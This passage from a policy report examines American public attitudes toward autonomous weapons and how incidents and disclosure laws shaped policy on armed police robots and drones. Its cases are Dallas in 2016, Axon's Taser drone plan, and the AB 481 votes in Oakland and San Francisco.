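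The result went in the same direction whether those countries were rivals or allies. Fear can hardly explain why an ally's programme would have this effect. Perhaps people read it as a sign that the weapons are normal, or that the United States is falling behind. Horowitz has put the fear explanation strongly, telling students that once people heard adversaries had the technology, "those morals qualms go away", according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. But in the Gallup figures, 47% of Americans did not support development even in that case.

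The 2025 experiment also found that foreign competition did not affect support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. A person can want the United States to have the weapon if others do, and still prefer that nobody had it. Arms-control treaties depend on people holding both beliefs, so the argument that rivals are developing the weapon is a better case for building it than for refusing to negotiate about it.

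### Weapons that people reject by type

Experiments about a weapon's accuracy or about rivals show that opposition to it can weaken. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) used a conjoint experiment to test a question from research on weapon taboos, which is whether people reject certain types of weapon even when the results are equal. In a conjoint experiment, each respondent repeatedly compares pairs of options whose features a computer has drawn at random, whereas an ordinary survey experiment varies one or two details of a story.

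In this study, 1,046 Americans judged possible American strikes on a munitions factory supplying warships in a conflict over the East China Sea. The factory was Chinese or Russian. The weapon was conventional, cyber, cluster, chemical, biological or nuclear. The chance of success was 95% or 65%, and the strike would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount" of people. These options gave 72 possible strikes. Each participant saw 20 strikes in ten pairs, rated their approval of each, and then chose one from every pair, which yielded 20,920 judgements.

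The computer drew each feature separately, so the nuclear and conventional strikes in the data were on average equally deadly, equally likely to succeed and equally often aimed at China. Subtracting the average approval of conventional strikes from that of nuclear strikes therefore gives the effect of the word "nuclear" and whatever people associate with it, which researchers call the average marginal component effect.

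Casualties had the largest effect, but respondents still had a clear order of preference among weapons. Cyber attacks were most popular, followed by conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Respondents chose the nuclear strike in only 32.7% of its pairings, compared with the 50% expected if they were indifferent. When a nuclear strike was likely to succeed and the alternative was less likely to, 76% chose the non-nuclear option. An influential 2013 experiment by Press, Sagan and Valentino had found that people preferred the more effective nuclear strike. Allison and colleagues suggest that a wider range of alternatives explains part of the difference, so a respondent who sees only two options may accept one they would avoid if they had six.

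The experiment did not include autonomous weapons, but it shows how people respond to a weapon that is taboo. Most refused nuclear weapons even when refusing lowered the odds of success by 30 points. In the Prague experiment, only a little over a third refused the autonomous drone when refusing meant more risk to civilians. Refusing had different consequences in the two experiments, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that Americans see autonomy as a serious drawback that other advantages can outweigh, rather than as a taboo comparable to the nuclear one.

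### Films, dehumanisation and blame

Films about murderous robots are a plausible source of the aversion. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this idea in a 2018 survey experiment, "Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No". However, when Carpenter's respondents explained their views in their own words in 2013, only a very small number of opponents mentioned a robot uprising, as she wrote on the political science site Good Authority. Most wrote about conscience, humanity and civilians.

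In *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (2025), Paul Lushenko of George Washington University examines the claim that new weapons make killing easier to accept by making the victims seem less human. He distinguishes animalistic dehumanisation, which likens people to animals and works through disgust, from mechanistic dehumanisation, which reduces them to data or objects and works through indifference. Words often convey the first kind, while images such as a drone's camera feed often convey the second.

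Lushenko and colleagues designed an experiment for representative samples of Americans and Israelis that varies how the target appears, in words or in pictures, and whether an operator or a machine decides to strike. Lushenko expects pictures to have the stronger effect. When he described the work in November 2025, the American survey was complete, but he had no results to report. His earlier experiments on drone strikes are a reason for caution, since changing a target's skin colour or sex did not raise support.

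The evidence on blame is better. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments with a representative American sample and varied how autonomous the system was. The more autonomous it was, the less people blamed its operator for a mistake that killed civilians, and the less they trusted the operator. The reduced blame could reassure politicians and commanders somewhat, but it is also what campaigners mean when they warn that nobody will answer for the deaths.

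Zwald and colleagues found little change in how reliable people thought the system was, whereas respondents in Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka's Prague survey guessed that the autonomous drone would make many more mistakes. This is probably because the Prague survey showed everyone both drones, while people who judge a single system have nothing to compare it with. The same difference helps explain why 38% of Horowitz's uninformed respondents supported autonomous weapons but only 7% of the Prague control group picked one, since a person can find such a weapon acceptable and still prefer a pilot.

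### Carpenter against Horowitz

In 2012, Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons could offend the Martens Clause, a passage in the Hague Conventions that refers states to the "dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule covers a weapon. Carpenter ran the 2013 survey to see whether the public felt that way, and found that most Americans did. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say so because opposition depended on context.

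Carpenter replied in March 2016 that the experiment's questions were leading, because respondents who had to assume that a weapon was necessary and effective had to set aside the doubts that cause the opposition. Carpenter also objected that the experiment offered only favourable context, when people in the earlier survey had worried about malfunctions, dead civilians and wars that would be easier to start. Carpenter compared this to surveys about torture. A ticking-bomb scenario in which torture is sure to work will raise support for it, but most Americans continued to oppose torture through the Bush years even when surveys used such scenarios. Carpenter took conscience to mean what people think is moral, and argued that the experiment had measured when they would depart from it for practical reasons.

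Horowitz answered that the paper tested whether context matters and had never claimed to measure the public conscience. It used favourable context because Carpenter had already shown opposition, and he argued that researchers learn how firm opposition is by challenging it. He also disputed that Carpenter's question was neutral, since it mixed views about autonomy with views about weapons, and a pacifist would oppose any weapon, autonomous or not. He argued that most people know little about the subject, so their first answers show only what they think at the time, and they will form lasting views only as leaders debate the issue. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, a longer version of his reply, adds that nothing in the Martens Clause stops people from weighing costs and benefits when they decide what is right.

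The later experiments show that Carpenter was right that the aversion is real and concerns autonomy, because it appears even when the alternative is another lethal drone. That also answers Horowitz's point about pacifists. Carpenter's complaint about one-sided designs still applies to the Prague experiment, in which no participants read that the autonomous drone was riskier. The omission matters less there, since most people already assumed the drone was riskier and only 7% had initially chosen it.

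Whether a shift in support shows that opinion is weak depends on which favourable fact caused it. Someone who changes sides because fewer villagers would die is making a moral judgement, and Carpenter herself counted the protection of civilians as a moral argument. Their shift doesn't show weak opinion, because their earlier view rested on a belief about accuracy. That belief was reasonable in 2022, when Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka judged that no existing technology could tell lawful from unlawful targets as well as a human. Carpenter's objection is stronger against appeals to troop protection and foreign competition, which give people a reason to accept the weapon without addressing their moral worry about it.

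For the purposes of the Martens Clause, majority opposition is good evidence of what people think of autonomous weapons as they now imagine them, but it does little to show that they would reject a weapon that had proved more careful than soldiers. A survey that asks people to assume such a weapon exists cannot establish that one does.

### Which arguments move opinion most

The ranking below orders the arguments by the size of the change, but the studies measured different things. The Prague experiment asked people to choose between two drones, which produces bigger swings than asking about support, so the difference in effect between the first and second rows is probably smaller than it looks.

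| Argument | Change in opinion | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon misidentifies fewer civilians than a human-piloted one | From about 13% to about 61% choosing it | Randomised in the United States; risk information also mattered in Brazil, Germany and China |
| Other countries are developing it | Up 14 to 15 points in support for development | Two polls, with a randomised experiment that confirms the direction |
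| It protects troops or works better than other weapons | Significantly more support, though half stayed opposed | Randomised, with one American convenience sample |
| It makes as many mistakes as a human-piloted one, and no more | From 7% to about 13% choosing it | Randomised, but only just beyond chance |
| Officers will answer for unlawful deaths | None detected | Randomised; too small to rule out a minor effect |
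| The enemy is a terrorist group and not a state | None detected | Randomised in four countries |

Troop protection's position in the table is the least certain. Supporters give this reason unprompted more often than any other, so many of the people who find it persuasive may already have been in favour. The table omits arguments against the weapons because researchers have seldom tested them in randomised experiments. Horowitz strongly suspected that describing the weapons as worse than others would increase opposition, and Carpenter wanted that tested.

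No one knows how long these effects last. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka surveyed their respondents again after a month, but the second survey measured concern for dignity, and the first had ended with a short debriefing meant to undo the influence of the invented statistics. The effect of reading a single paragraph would probably fade for most people within days. A government that repeated a claim about accuracy for years, and had real results to support it, might have a more lasting influence.

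Such support might also be fragile. Experimental psychologists have found that people forgive errors by humans more readily than errors by machines, so one widely reported strike on the wrong building could lower approval of an autonomous weapon more than the same mistake would lower approval of a pilot.

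## How violent incidents change police policy on armed robots and drones

Two violent incidents have probably done the most to put armed police machines in the American news. In Dallas in 2016, police killed a gunman with a robot carrying explosives. In 2022, days after the Uvalde school shooting, the company that makes Tasers proposed mounting them on drones and keeping the drones in schools. Both incidents started a national argument, but lawmakers did little in response. The company paused its plan after its own advisers resigned, and no public body had ordered it to do so.

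### Dallas, July 2016

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, opened fire in Dallas at the end of a march against police killings of black men. The FBI counted five officers killed and nine people wounded, seven of them officers, according to the Homeland Security Digital Library's *Dallas Police Shooting*.

Johnson then held off police for about three hours. After negotiations and an exchange of gunfire, Police Chief David Brown approved a plan to attach explosives to one of the department's bomb-disposal robots. Officers steered it close to Johnson and set off a pound of C4, a plastic explosive, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *No charges for Dallas officers who killed sniper during rally* (2018). The explosion killed Johnson, the first person a US police department had killed with a robot.

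Brown was the first to define the problem, which he described as the safety of his officers. He told CNN that Sunday that he "would do it again" in the same circumstances, and that any hesitation would have given the gunman a chance to hurt more people (McGurty, 2016, *Dallas police chief defends use of robot to kill gunman*). New York's police commissioner, William Bratton, backed him. Critics said the tactic blurred the line between policing and warfare, and that the police could have negotiated for longer, waited or used a sniper. A sniper would also have killed Johnson, so that part of the criticism was more about the machine and the precedent than the death.

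The only formal review was a criminal one. Prosecutors had to put the case to a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges, as they do with every police shooting, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. On 31 January 2018, almost 19 months after the attack, the grand jury declined to charge anyone. The authorities had withheld ballistic reports and transcripts of the negotiations, KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) reports, so outsiders could not judge whether talking to Johnson had stopped being useful. The grand jury could decide only whether these officers had committed a crime, not whether police departments should use robots as weapons.

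Pollsters that month mostly asked about subjects other than the robot. In a Gallup poll of 13 to 17 July, Americans named race relations and racism as the country's most important problem. In a poll reported by CBS News, 41% agreed with the Black Lives Matter movement and 25% disagreed. Yokley's *Poll* (2016) reported that voters were more worried about violence against police than about police brutality. This last result suggests that Brown had a sympathetic audience, but it doesn't measure opinion of the robot.

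The closest thing to a measure of public acceptance is a survey described in Good Authority's *This one chart shows what Americans believe about protests and police responses*. In October 2015, nine months before the attack, political scientists Christian Davenport, David Armstrong and Thomas Zeitzoff surveyed 1,200 Americans, 600 of them African American. Each question paired a randomly chosen police action, from a list of 21, with a randomly chosen protester action, from a list of 24, and asked which was more severe. The researchers called two actions proportional when respondents rated them about equally severe, and assumed that people would accept a proportional response. Respondents rated shooting people with live ammunition about as severe as destroying police cars or throwing rocks. From this the researchers concluded that Americans would accept a police robot that killed in response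 to a targeted assassination, though perhaps not in other circumstances.

That conclusion is plausible, but the survey supports it only weakly. No question mentioned robots, and rating two actions as equally severe is different from approving of one as a response to the other. Respondents also rated "forcibly disappearing" people as proportional to throwing rocks, and the researchers wondered whether respondents had understood the phrase.

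After Dallas police used a robot to kill a man who had just killed five officers, legislators mostly left the tactic alone. Few people had an interest in speaking up for him, and the tactic stayed legal without any new law. The case was remembered mainly as a precedent. When San Francisco's supervisors voted on police robots in 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022) still cited Dallas as the first case, but the supervisors held the vote because California law required one.

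### Uvalde and the Taser drone, May and June 2022

On 24 May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. Police thought it too dangerous to enter the classroom and waited down the hall for 70 minutes, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school*. Another gunman had attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, ten days earlier.

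On 2 June 2022, Axon, formerly called Taser, announced that it was developing a remotely operated Taser drone to stop school shootings. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, proposed that drones be kept inside schools and that Axon link the schools' cameras to the police. Once a human operator gave the signal, a drone would fly to the gunman and disable him, in under a minute by Smith's account. Smith compared the drones to fire sprinklers and wrote, "Now is the time to make this technology a reality," as quoted by Barrett (2022) in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*.

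Axon's AI Ethics Board of 12 outside experts had already spent more than a year on a narrower idea called Project Ion, in which police would use a Taser drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The members quickly ruled out crowd control and border patrol, but they seriously considered using the drone in a standoff like the one in Dallas, where a shock from a distance might save a life. Police members described cases in their own departments where it could have.

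A few weeks before the announcement, the board voted 8 to 4 against even a pilot study. The members feared that police would use force more often if it were easy and remote, and that a person on a screen would seem less human to the operator. Barry Friedman, the New York University law professor who chaired the meeting, also argued that some of the roughly 18,000 US police agencies would be careless whatever safeguards Axon built in.

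Axon's plan for schools relied on drones armed with Tasers, which cannot penetrate the body armour that school gunmen often wear. A gunman could also block a drone by shutting a classroom door, and Friedman recalled that Axon proposed cutting holes in the doors. The drones would also need constant live surveillance of the building, which the board had warned Axon against for years.

On 6 June nine of the 12 members resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that the announcement struck many of them as "trading on the tragedy" of Uvalde and Buffalo, and that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them. Only eight members had voted against the pilot. Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organiser in Chicago, had supported it but still resigned. To her, at least, the school plan and the way Smith launched it must have mattered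 more than any objection to Taser drones as such.

Axon announced a pause the same day. In a statement carried by Government Fleet, Smith said his passion for stopping mass shootings had led the company to move quickly, and that the drone was "an idea, not a product". Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reports that Friedman had asked why there was any hurry, since Axon could not have had a drone ready for a couple of years. The digital-rights group EFF (2022) thanked the people who had objected on social media, and described companies that sell police technology as "another pressure point" when police are hard to hold to account.

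### What Axon has done since the pause

Axon remained interested in Taser drones after the pause stopped the launch. In September 2022, it set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council led by an Axon executive. The council reviewed a limited number of products a year, and by September 2023 Axon had posted no public reports from it on the company website, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). In January 2023, seven months after the pause, Smith showed new drone technology at the company's TaserCon conference and announced partnerships with several drone makers. That month, the former board members published their own report, in which they called for local lawmakers to approve any Taser drone first and for a human to make every decision to use force.

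That year a shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, proposed that Axon stop developing the drones. Axon replied with an estimate that police could have used a less-lethal drone instead of guns in 57% of fatal police shootings, but did not share the analysis behind the figure when The Markup asked. The estimate does not concern school shootings, so the company was defending the drone with the argument for Project Ion, the version that its ethics board had considered and narrowly understood as the strongest case. Even if the 57% is right, it covers only the shootings a drone might prevent, while the board was worried about the additional shocks police would give people they would not have shot.

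In July 2023, Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which can distract a suspect with a bang as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. That September, Axon told The Markup that it had no Taser drone for sale. In an October 2025 interview, Axon's president, Josh Isner, described drones that would be housed in school rooftops, fly to a shooter by themselves and aim with targeting software, while police kept the decision to use force, according to TBPN Digest's summary, *Axon president Josh Isner on AI-powered policing, the $630M Prepared acquisition* (2025). These drones would be more autonomous than the remotely operated drone of 2022.

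Smith's letter in Axon's 2025–26 annual report (Axon, 2026) includes "drones and robotics" in its list of products but does not mention a Taser drone. In November 2026, Axon invested $1.2 billion in the American drone maker Skydio, after the two companies had considered a full acquisition. *Axon invests $1.2B in Skydio after companies reject acquisition* (Page, 2026) reports that the deal gives Axon a non-voting minority stake and makes it Skydio's only distributor to public safety customers in the United States and Canada. Axon promotes the drones as a way to reach emergencies sooner and says they have cut some agencies' response times by as much as 65%, according to *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S* (Roebuck, 2026). The investment means that a future Taser drone would have a ready aircraft and many police customers, but it is not evidence that Axon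 will arm Skydio's drones.

### How the incidents differ

Both incidents were clearly focusing events, but the Dallas incident led to no new laws, so such an event is not enough on its own to change policy. A third case, in which a police machine made the news but caused no controversy, helps show what else matters.

In June 2026, Sacramento County deputies tracked a wanted man, Austin Carter, to a house where he had barricaded himself in the garage. A drone's camera showed him gripping a large knife and not responding. Deputies taped a vehicle-recovery magnet to a drone, and the pilot flew it within inches of Carter until the magnet pulled the knife out of his hand. Carter turned out to be in an altered state of consciousness and was not waiting in ambush, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026). His only reported injury was a minor bite from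 a police dog. The sheriff's office praised the pilot's creativity and skill, Curl (2026) reported in *California Deputies Use Drone To Disarm Suspect in ‘Nationwide First’*.

| | Dallas, 2016 | Uvalde, 2022 | Sacramento, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | Five officers killed and nine people wounded; then the gunman | 19 children and two teachers killed | The suspect, slightly, by a dog |
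| Role of the machine | Police used it in the incident | A company proposed it as the remedy | Police used it in the incident |
| Alternatives in view | Waiting, more negotiation, a sniper | Faster entry by police; measures without armed drones | Sending in officers, at greater risk |
| Who decided | The police chief | Axon's chief executive | The deputies |
| Vote by officials | None | None | None |
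| What followed | No charges, few laws | A pause after four days | Praise; no policy dispute in the first reports |

In Dallas, the robot's target had harmed police officers, so the machine was easy to defend as protection. Axon's drones would have spent every day in the same rooms as the people they were supposed to protect, with cameras running, in case a gunman came. Parents had to consider the risk of a drone making a mistake as well as the risk of a gunman.

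Timing mattered too. In Dallas, Johnson was dead before anyone could object, so opponents could ask only for a rule about future cases. Axon's opponents could object before the drone existed, so Smith had to show that it would work, and closed doors and body armour made that hard. Uvalde was also an awkward case for promoting a drone because the public could see a simpler failure in the 70 minutes that officers stood in a corridor. Smith could reply that they had waited because going in was dangerous, and that a drone might remove that sort of danger.

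The cases also differed in who could object. No official had to vote in any of the three, so elected politicians could stay out of them. Dallas had no other body with a reason to object in public. Axon had an advisory board, and nine of its members resigned in one day, which customers and shareholders would read about. But a company can end its own pause whenever it likes, while repealing a statute would take a majority vote.

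Of the three incidents, Sacramento's is the most likely to have changed nothing, though a few months are too short to rule out a later effect. Police there used a drone and a magnet to take away a weapon, a striking new use that was labeled a "nationwide first", but nobody was hurt and nobody proposed a rule. Novelty alone seems to get a police machine into the news for only a day or two. Three cases, all chosen because they are well known or instructive, cannot prove which of these differences mattered.

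### Whether incidents only speed up plans already made

A sceptic could say that focusing events get too much credit, because companies and police departments already know what they want and a shooting gives them the moment to ask for it. Axon fits this view well. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, described a Taser drone stopping a shooting at a daycare centre in his 2019 book, *The End of Killing*, three years before Uvalde. In the story, software detects the gunfire, a small drone drops into the room within a second, and police fire the Taser remotely. Smith already had the idea and the setting, so Uvalde affected the timing of his proposal.

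Dallas fits less well. The department owned the robot for defusing bombs, and Brown's officers improvised the weapon during the standoff. There seems to have been no existing plan for armed police robots that the attack could speed up, and little policy followed. The sceptic can accept this too, since an incident should change little policy when no plan already exists. The two accounts are therefore hard to distinguish using the cases alone.

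The Uvalde shooting may have delayed the Taser drone by leading Smith to present the most contested version first. Axon could have gone ahead with the Project Ion pilot despite the ethics board's 8 to 4 vote against it, and the board had set out the controls a responsible pilot would need in case it went ahead. Because of the school announcement, Axon lost most of the board and paused both projects. The pause did not bind other companies, and The Texas Tribune's *Photos* reports that the Texas firm Campus Guardian Angel has since pitched remotely piloted drones for schools.

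Counting purchases over several years would give better evidence of whether a violent incident creates new demand for armed robots or only brings existing plans forward. Suppose ten police departments a year would have bought armed robots without the incident. If the incident only brings plans forward, purchases might rise to 20 in the first year and fall to five in each of the next two, for the same three-year total of 30. If it creates new demand, purchases might rise to 20 and then return to ten a year, for a total of 40. The first year, which is the one journalists write about, is the same in both cases. The same method would work for bills that restrict the machines.

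Such a count would still need a comparison, because purchases might have been rising for other reasons, such as falling prices. Researchers could compare departments in the state where an attack happened with similar departments elsewhere, although news of an attack like Dallas or Uvalde reaches every department at once. For a single company, dated documents would be more useful. If Axon had a budget and a launch date for school drones before 24 May 2022, the shooting changed only the timing of the announcement. If the school programme first appeared in its plans that week, the shooting led Axon to start a project that had previously been only a scene in a book.

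## How local disclosure rules turn police robots into a public vote

No public body voted on the Dallas robot or Axon's Taser drone, because no law required a vote. California has had such a law since 2022. Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481) requires local police to list their military-style equipment, state how they may use it, and get that document approved in public. In Oakland and San Francisco, this process revealed that police wanted the option to kill with a robot. Oakland's police dropped the idea before the city council voted, while San Francisco's supervisors approved it and reversed the decision a week later.

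### What AB 481 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AB 481 on 30 September 2021. All ten of its sponsors were Democrats, and it passed the Assembly 48 to 25 and the Senate 24 to 11, according to LegiScan's *CA AB481* (2021). The California Legislature's *AB-481 Law enforcement and state agencies* opens with findings that military equipment raises the risk of civilian deaths and that police deploy it more often in low-income Black and Brown communities.

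The California Department of Justice's *Guidance for Preparing Assembly Bill 481 “Military Equipment” Use Policies* (2024) explains that equipment can count as "military equipment" even if it never belonged to the military and doesn't resemble anything the military uses. The law lists 15 categories, starting with remotely piloted ground vehicles and drones, armed or not. The others include armoured vehicles, explosive tools for breaking down doors, assault rifles, tear gas and launchers for rubber bullets. Standard-issue service weapons are exempt.

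For each type of equipment, the police must describe what it can do, how many they have or want, what it costs, what they may use it for, which rules govern it and what training its users need. They must post the policy online at least 30 days before any public hearing on it. The body that oversees the department, usually a city council, must then discuss it in an open session and take public comment.

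The council can approve the policy only by ordinance. It must first find that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe and that the policy protects people's rights. Each year after approval, the police must publish a report on how they used the equipment and hold a public meeting about it, and the council must vote on whether to renew its approval.

The law also required police to start seeking approval for existing equipment by 1 May 2022, and to stop using it if the council had not approved it within 180 days. They also need approval to use existing equipment in a new way. Read literally, this forbids improvising a weapon from a bomb-disposal robot, as Dallas police did, unless a council has already approved that use.

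### Oakland's shotgun robot

Oakland's discussion began on 21 September 2022, in a subcommittee of the civilian commission that oversees the city's police. Members were discussing the "PAN disruptor", a bomb-squad tool that fits on a robot and usually fires a blank shotgun shell or pressurised water at a suspected bomb. Subcommittee member Jennifer Tu asked whether a live round would fit. Tu was also a fellow at the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation that tracks police weapons. Lieutenant Omar Daza-Quiroz said it would, according to The Intercept's *Oakland Cops Hope to Arm Robots With Lethal Shotguns* (2022).

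Daza-Quiroz said the department did not plan to use live rounds, then described a gunman barricaded in a house, out of officers' reach. When Tu proposed a written ban, he objected, asking, "what if we need it for some situation later on?" Another lieutenant argued that the officers in Dallas had not expected to deliver a bomb by robot either.

After weeks of negotiation, the police accepted a ban on using robots offensively against people, except to deliver pepper spray. Tu suspected that they compromised because of the deadline rather than because they had changed their minds, since the department could have lost the right to operate its robots at all if the argument had continued.

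In The Intercept's article, published on 17 October, Daza-Quiroz said the department was still looking into lethal options. The next afternoon, the Oakland Police Department's *Message from OPD* (2022) announced that the department "no longer wanted to explore that particular option". It attributed the decision to discussions with the chief and the executive team, but the timing suggests the publicity had some influence.

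An unsigned copy of the resulting policy, the Oakland Police Department's *Departmental General Order I-26*, forbids live rounds in the disruptor. It also bars officers from using the disruptor, the glass-breaking tool or the robot's arm as force against a person, but leaves pepper spray available.

### San Francisco's line on robots

San Francisco's police had 17 ground robots, 12 of them working, and had never used one to attack anybody. The department's draft policy, which reached the Board of Supervisors in May 2022, did not address whether robots could use force. Aaron Peskin, who chaired the board's Rules Committee, added a line that barred police from using robots as force against anyone.

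The following week, the police crossed out the proposed ban on force by robots and replaced it with the city's first written permission for such force. The new text allowed robots as a deadly force option when the risk of death to the public or officers was imminent and outweighed any other option. Peskin accepted the change and told Mission Local (2022) that the department had made the case that lethal force might be the only option in some situations.

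Few people noticed the policy at first. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Rules Committee Meeting Minutes* (2022) lists six meetings on it between July and November. Nobody from the public spoke on 17 October, and only five people raised concerns on 14 November, when the committee recommended the policy by 3 to 0. Mission Local reported the policy's line on robots the week before the full board met.

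On 29 November, the supervisors debated for more than two hours. Hillary Ronen proposed changes to the policy, which failed 5 to 6. Peskin then won two amendments that tightened the police wording. One required officers to try other kinds of force or de-escalation first, or to conclude that they would not work. The other let only the chief and two senior deputies authorise the use of deadly force by robot. The amended ordinance passed 8 to 3, with Ronen, Dean Preston and Shamann Walton against, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Board of Supervisors Meeting Minutes* (2022) for that day.

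This was only the first of the two votes needed to pass an ordinance, so opponents had a week to change the result. The digital-rights group EFF urged residents to email their supervisors, and protesters gathered outside City Hall on Monday 5 December. The next day, the board barred police from using robots for deadly force.

The Associated Press' *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022) describes that decision as unanimous, while other accounts give the vote as 8 to 3. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Board of Supervisors Meeting Minutes* (2022) for 6 December show that the ban passed by 8 to 3 and that the whole equipment ordinance, which by then contained the ban, passed by 11 to 0.

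| Date in 2022 | Question before the supervisors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November | Ronen's changes to the equipment policy | Failed, 5–6 |
| 29 November | Require officers to try or rule out alternatives first | Passed, 9–2 |
| 29 November | Let only three senior officers authorise a deadly robot | Passed, 11–0 |
| 29 November | The whole ordinance, with deadly robots allowed | Passed, 8–3 |
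| 6 December | Delete the previous week's amendments | Passed, 6–5, then rescinded, 11–0 |
| 6 December | Delete them and ban deadly force by robots | Passed, 8–3 |
| 6 December | The whole ordinance, with the ban | Passed, 11–0 |
| 6 December | Send a copy of the robot section back to committee | Passed, 11–0 |
| 13 December | Final passage of the ordinance, with the ban | Passed, 10–1 |

Ronen and Walton had opposed deadly robots but voted no in the 6–5 vote, probably because deleting the amendments without adding a ban would have restored the earlier police wording, which still allowed robots to kill. Ronen then moved to rescind the result, and Peskin offered a new version with an explicit ban.

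Five supervisors who had voted for the ordinance on 29 November voted for the ban on 6 December. Three of them, Connie Chan, Gordon Mar and Myrna Melgar, had also backed Ronen's failed changes, so they may have been uneasy from the start. The other two were Peskin and Ahsha Safai. Mar said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to POLICE Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). Other supervisors said the public had not had enough time to discuss the question. A committee had the policy before it for months, but the permission for robots was added late.

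### The arguments over a deadly robot

The San Francisco Police Department presented the robot as a last resort against mass killing. In its *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), Chief William Scott argued that mass violence was becoming more common and that the city needed a way to save lives if it happened there. The department wanted to be able to send a robot with an explosive charge to break into a building where an armed person was hiding, and to incapacitate or disorient that person. It did not plan to put guns on robots, but it acknowledged that the charge could kill.

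Trained officers would operate the robot throughout. As in Dallas, it could stop a gunman without exposing more officers to his fire. If a similar attack happened in San Francisco, a ban could force the chief to choose between sending officers into gunfire and leaving the gunman free to keep killing.

Police leaders elsewhere also thought the press had treated the proposal unfairly. The Police Executive Research Forum, an association of police chiefs, complained in *Controversy Over Police Robots in San Francisco, and More* (2022) of headlines about "killer police robots" and "Robocop".

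Opponents thought the limits would mean little. EFF pointed out that the policy allowed police to bring robots to any arrest or warrant search. Once there, officers could use deadly force without trying alternatives if they concluded that those would fail. A police spokesman told Mission Local that the department had no specific plan for how a robot would kill, so supervisors had to decide whether to approve a power that nobody had described in detail.

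The American Civil Liberties Union has warned that an officer working through a robot knows less about the scene than one who is present, and so is more likely to use force wrongly or on the wrong person. Tu said there was "a really big difference between hurting someone right in front of you" and doing it through a screen. KQED reported that Preston told the board it was shocking to consider the power two years after the country had recognised that police were using unjustified deadly force, disproportionately against Black and Brown people. The Rutherford Institute, a civil-liberties group, also objected in *San Francisco Police Department's Proposed Use of Equipment Policy* (2022), out of concern about militarised police.

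Both sides relied on hypothetical cases, since American police had killed someone with a robot only once. EFF's point about arrests and searches concerned where robots could go, but the rule for killing was narrower. The weakness in the police case was the time a robot takes to deploy. Axios' *New ordinance lets police robots use lethal force* (2022) reports that Assistant Chief David Lazar cited the 2017 Las Vegas massacre as a possible use. The gunman there fired for only about ten minutes, and Oakland's policy notes that operators need time to prepare a robot and attach its tools. A robot is therefore more useful in a long siege, as in Dallas, when police also have more time to negotiate.

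### What has happened since

The final version of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022) includes the sentence "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." The San Francisco Police Department repeated that line in its *Response to AB 481 Letter of Inquiry* (2024), and it is still in the department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* posted online in 2026. The committee that received the robot section in December 2022 has evidently not produced a new permission that became law.

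The ban is narrower than Peskin's original sentence, which covered all force. In its 2022 statement, the police department classified the explosive charge as an intermediate force option unless it caused serious injury or death, so a future chief could argue that a charge meant only to stun is still allowed. A court or the board might well disagree.

Oversight weakened for a time. In 2024, San Francisco voters passed a measure backed by Mayor London Breed that let police use new technology without the supervisors' approval. State law still required the yearly equipment report, but Preston told 48 Hills (2024) that the police did not submit one in 2023. The reports have since resumed. The supervisors voted 11 to 0 to approve the 2024 report in July 2025 (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, 2025) and the 2025 report in June 2026 (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, *Resolution No. 390-26*,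 2026).

By then, the city had a new mayor, Daniel Lurie, and only three of the eight supervisors who had voted for the ban were still on the board. Two of the three who had voted against it, Matt Dorsey and Rafael Mandelman, also remained. The ban stayed in place despite this turnover, perhaps because nobody wanted to reopen the issue.

Public interest has faded. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that police used small throwable robots seven times in 2025 to locate suspects, with no injuries or complaints, and used the other robots only in training. The department held two community meetings about the report in February 2026, and no member of the public gave feedback at either (San Francisco Police Department, 2026).

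### How a written rule raised the cost of voting yes

AB 481 required police to state the permitted uses of a robot before they needed them. Without it, San Francisco's police would probably never have published a sentence about killing with robots, because the situation is rare and they had no plan for it. They could have waited and improvised, as the Dallas police did.

Once the sentence existed, journalists could easily quote it and report that a city was about to let police kill with robots, without having to find a victim or a leaked document. The committee had approved that wording with little public opposition in November, but by December a supervisor who voted for it could expect emails, protests and national ridicule.

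The benefit of voting yes was also hypothetical because, unlike in Dallas, no gunman was at large. But the supervisors' votes to let police kill with robots would be on the public record. That probably made it easier for some of them to change their votes.

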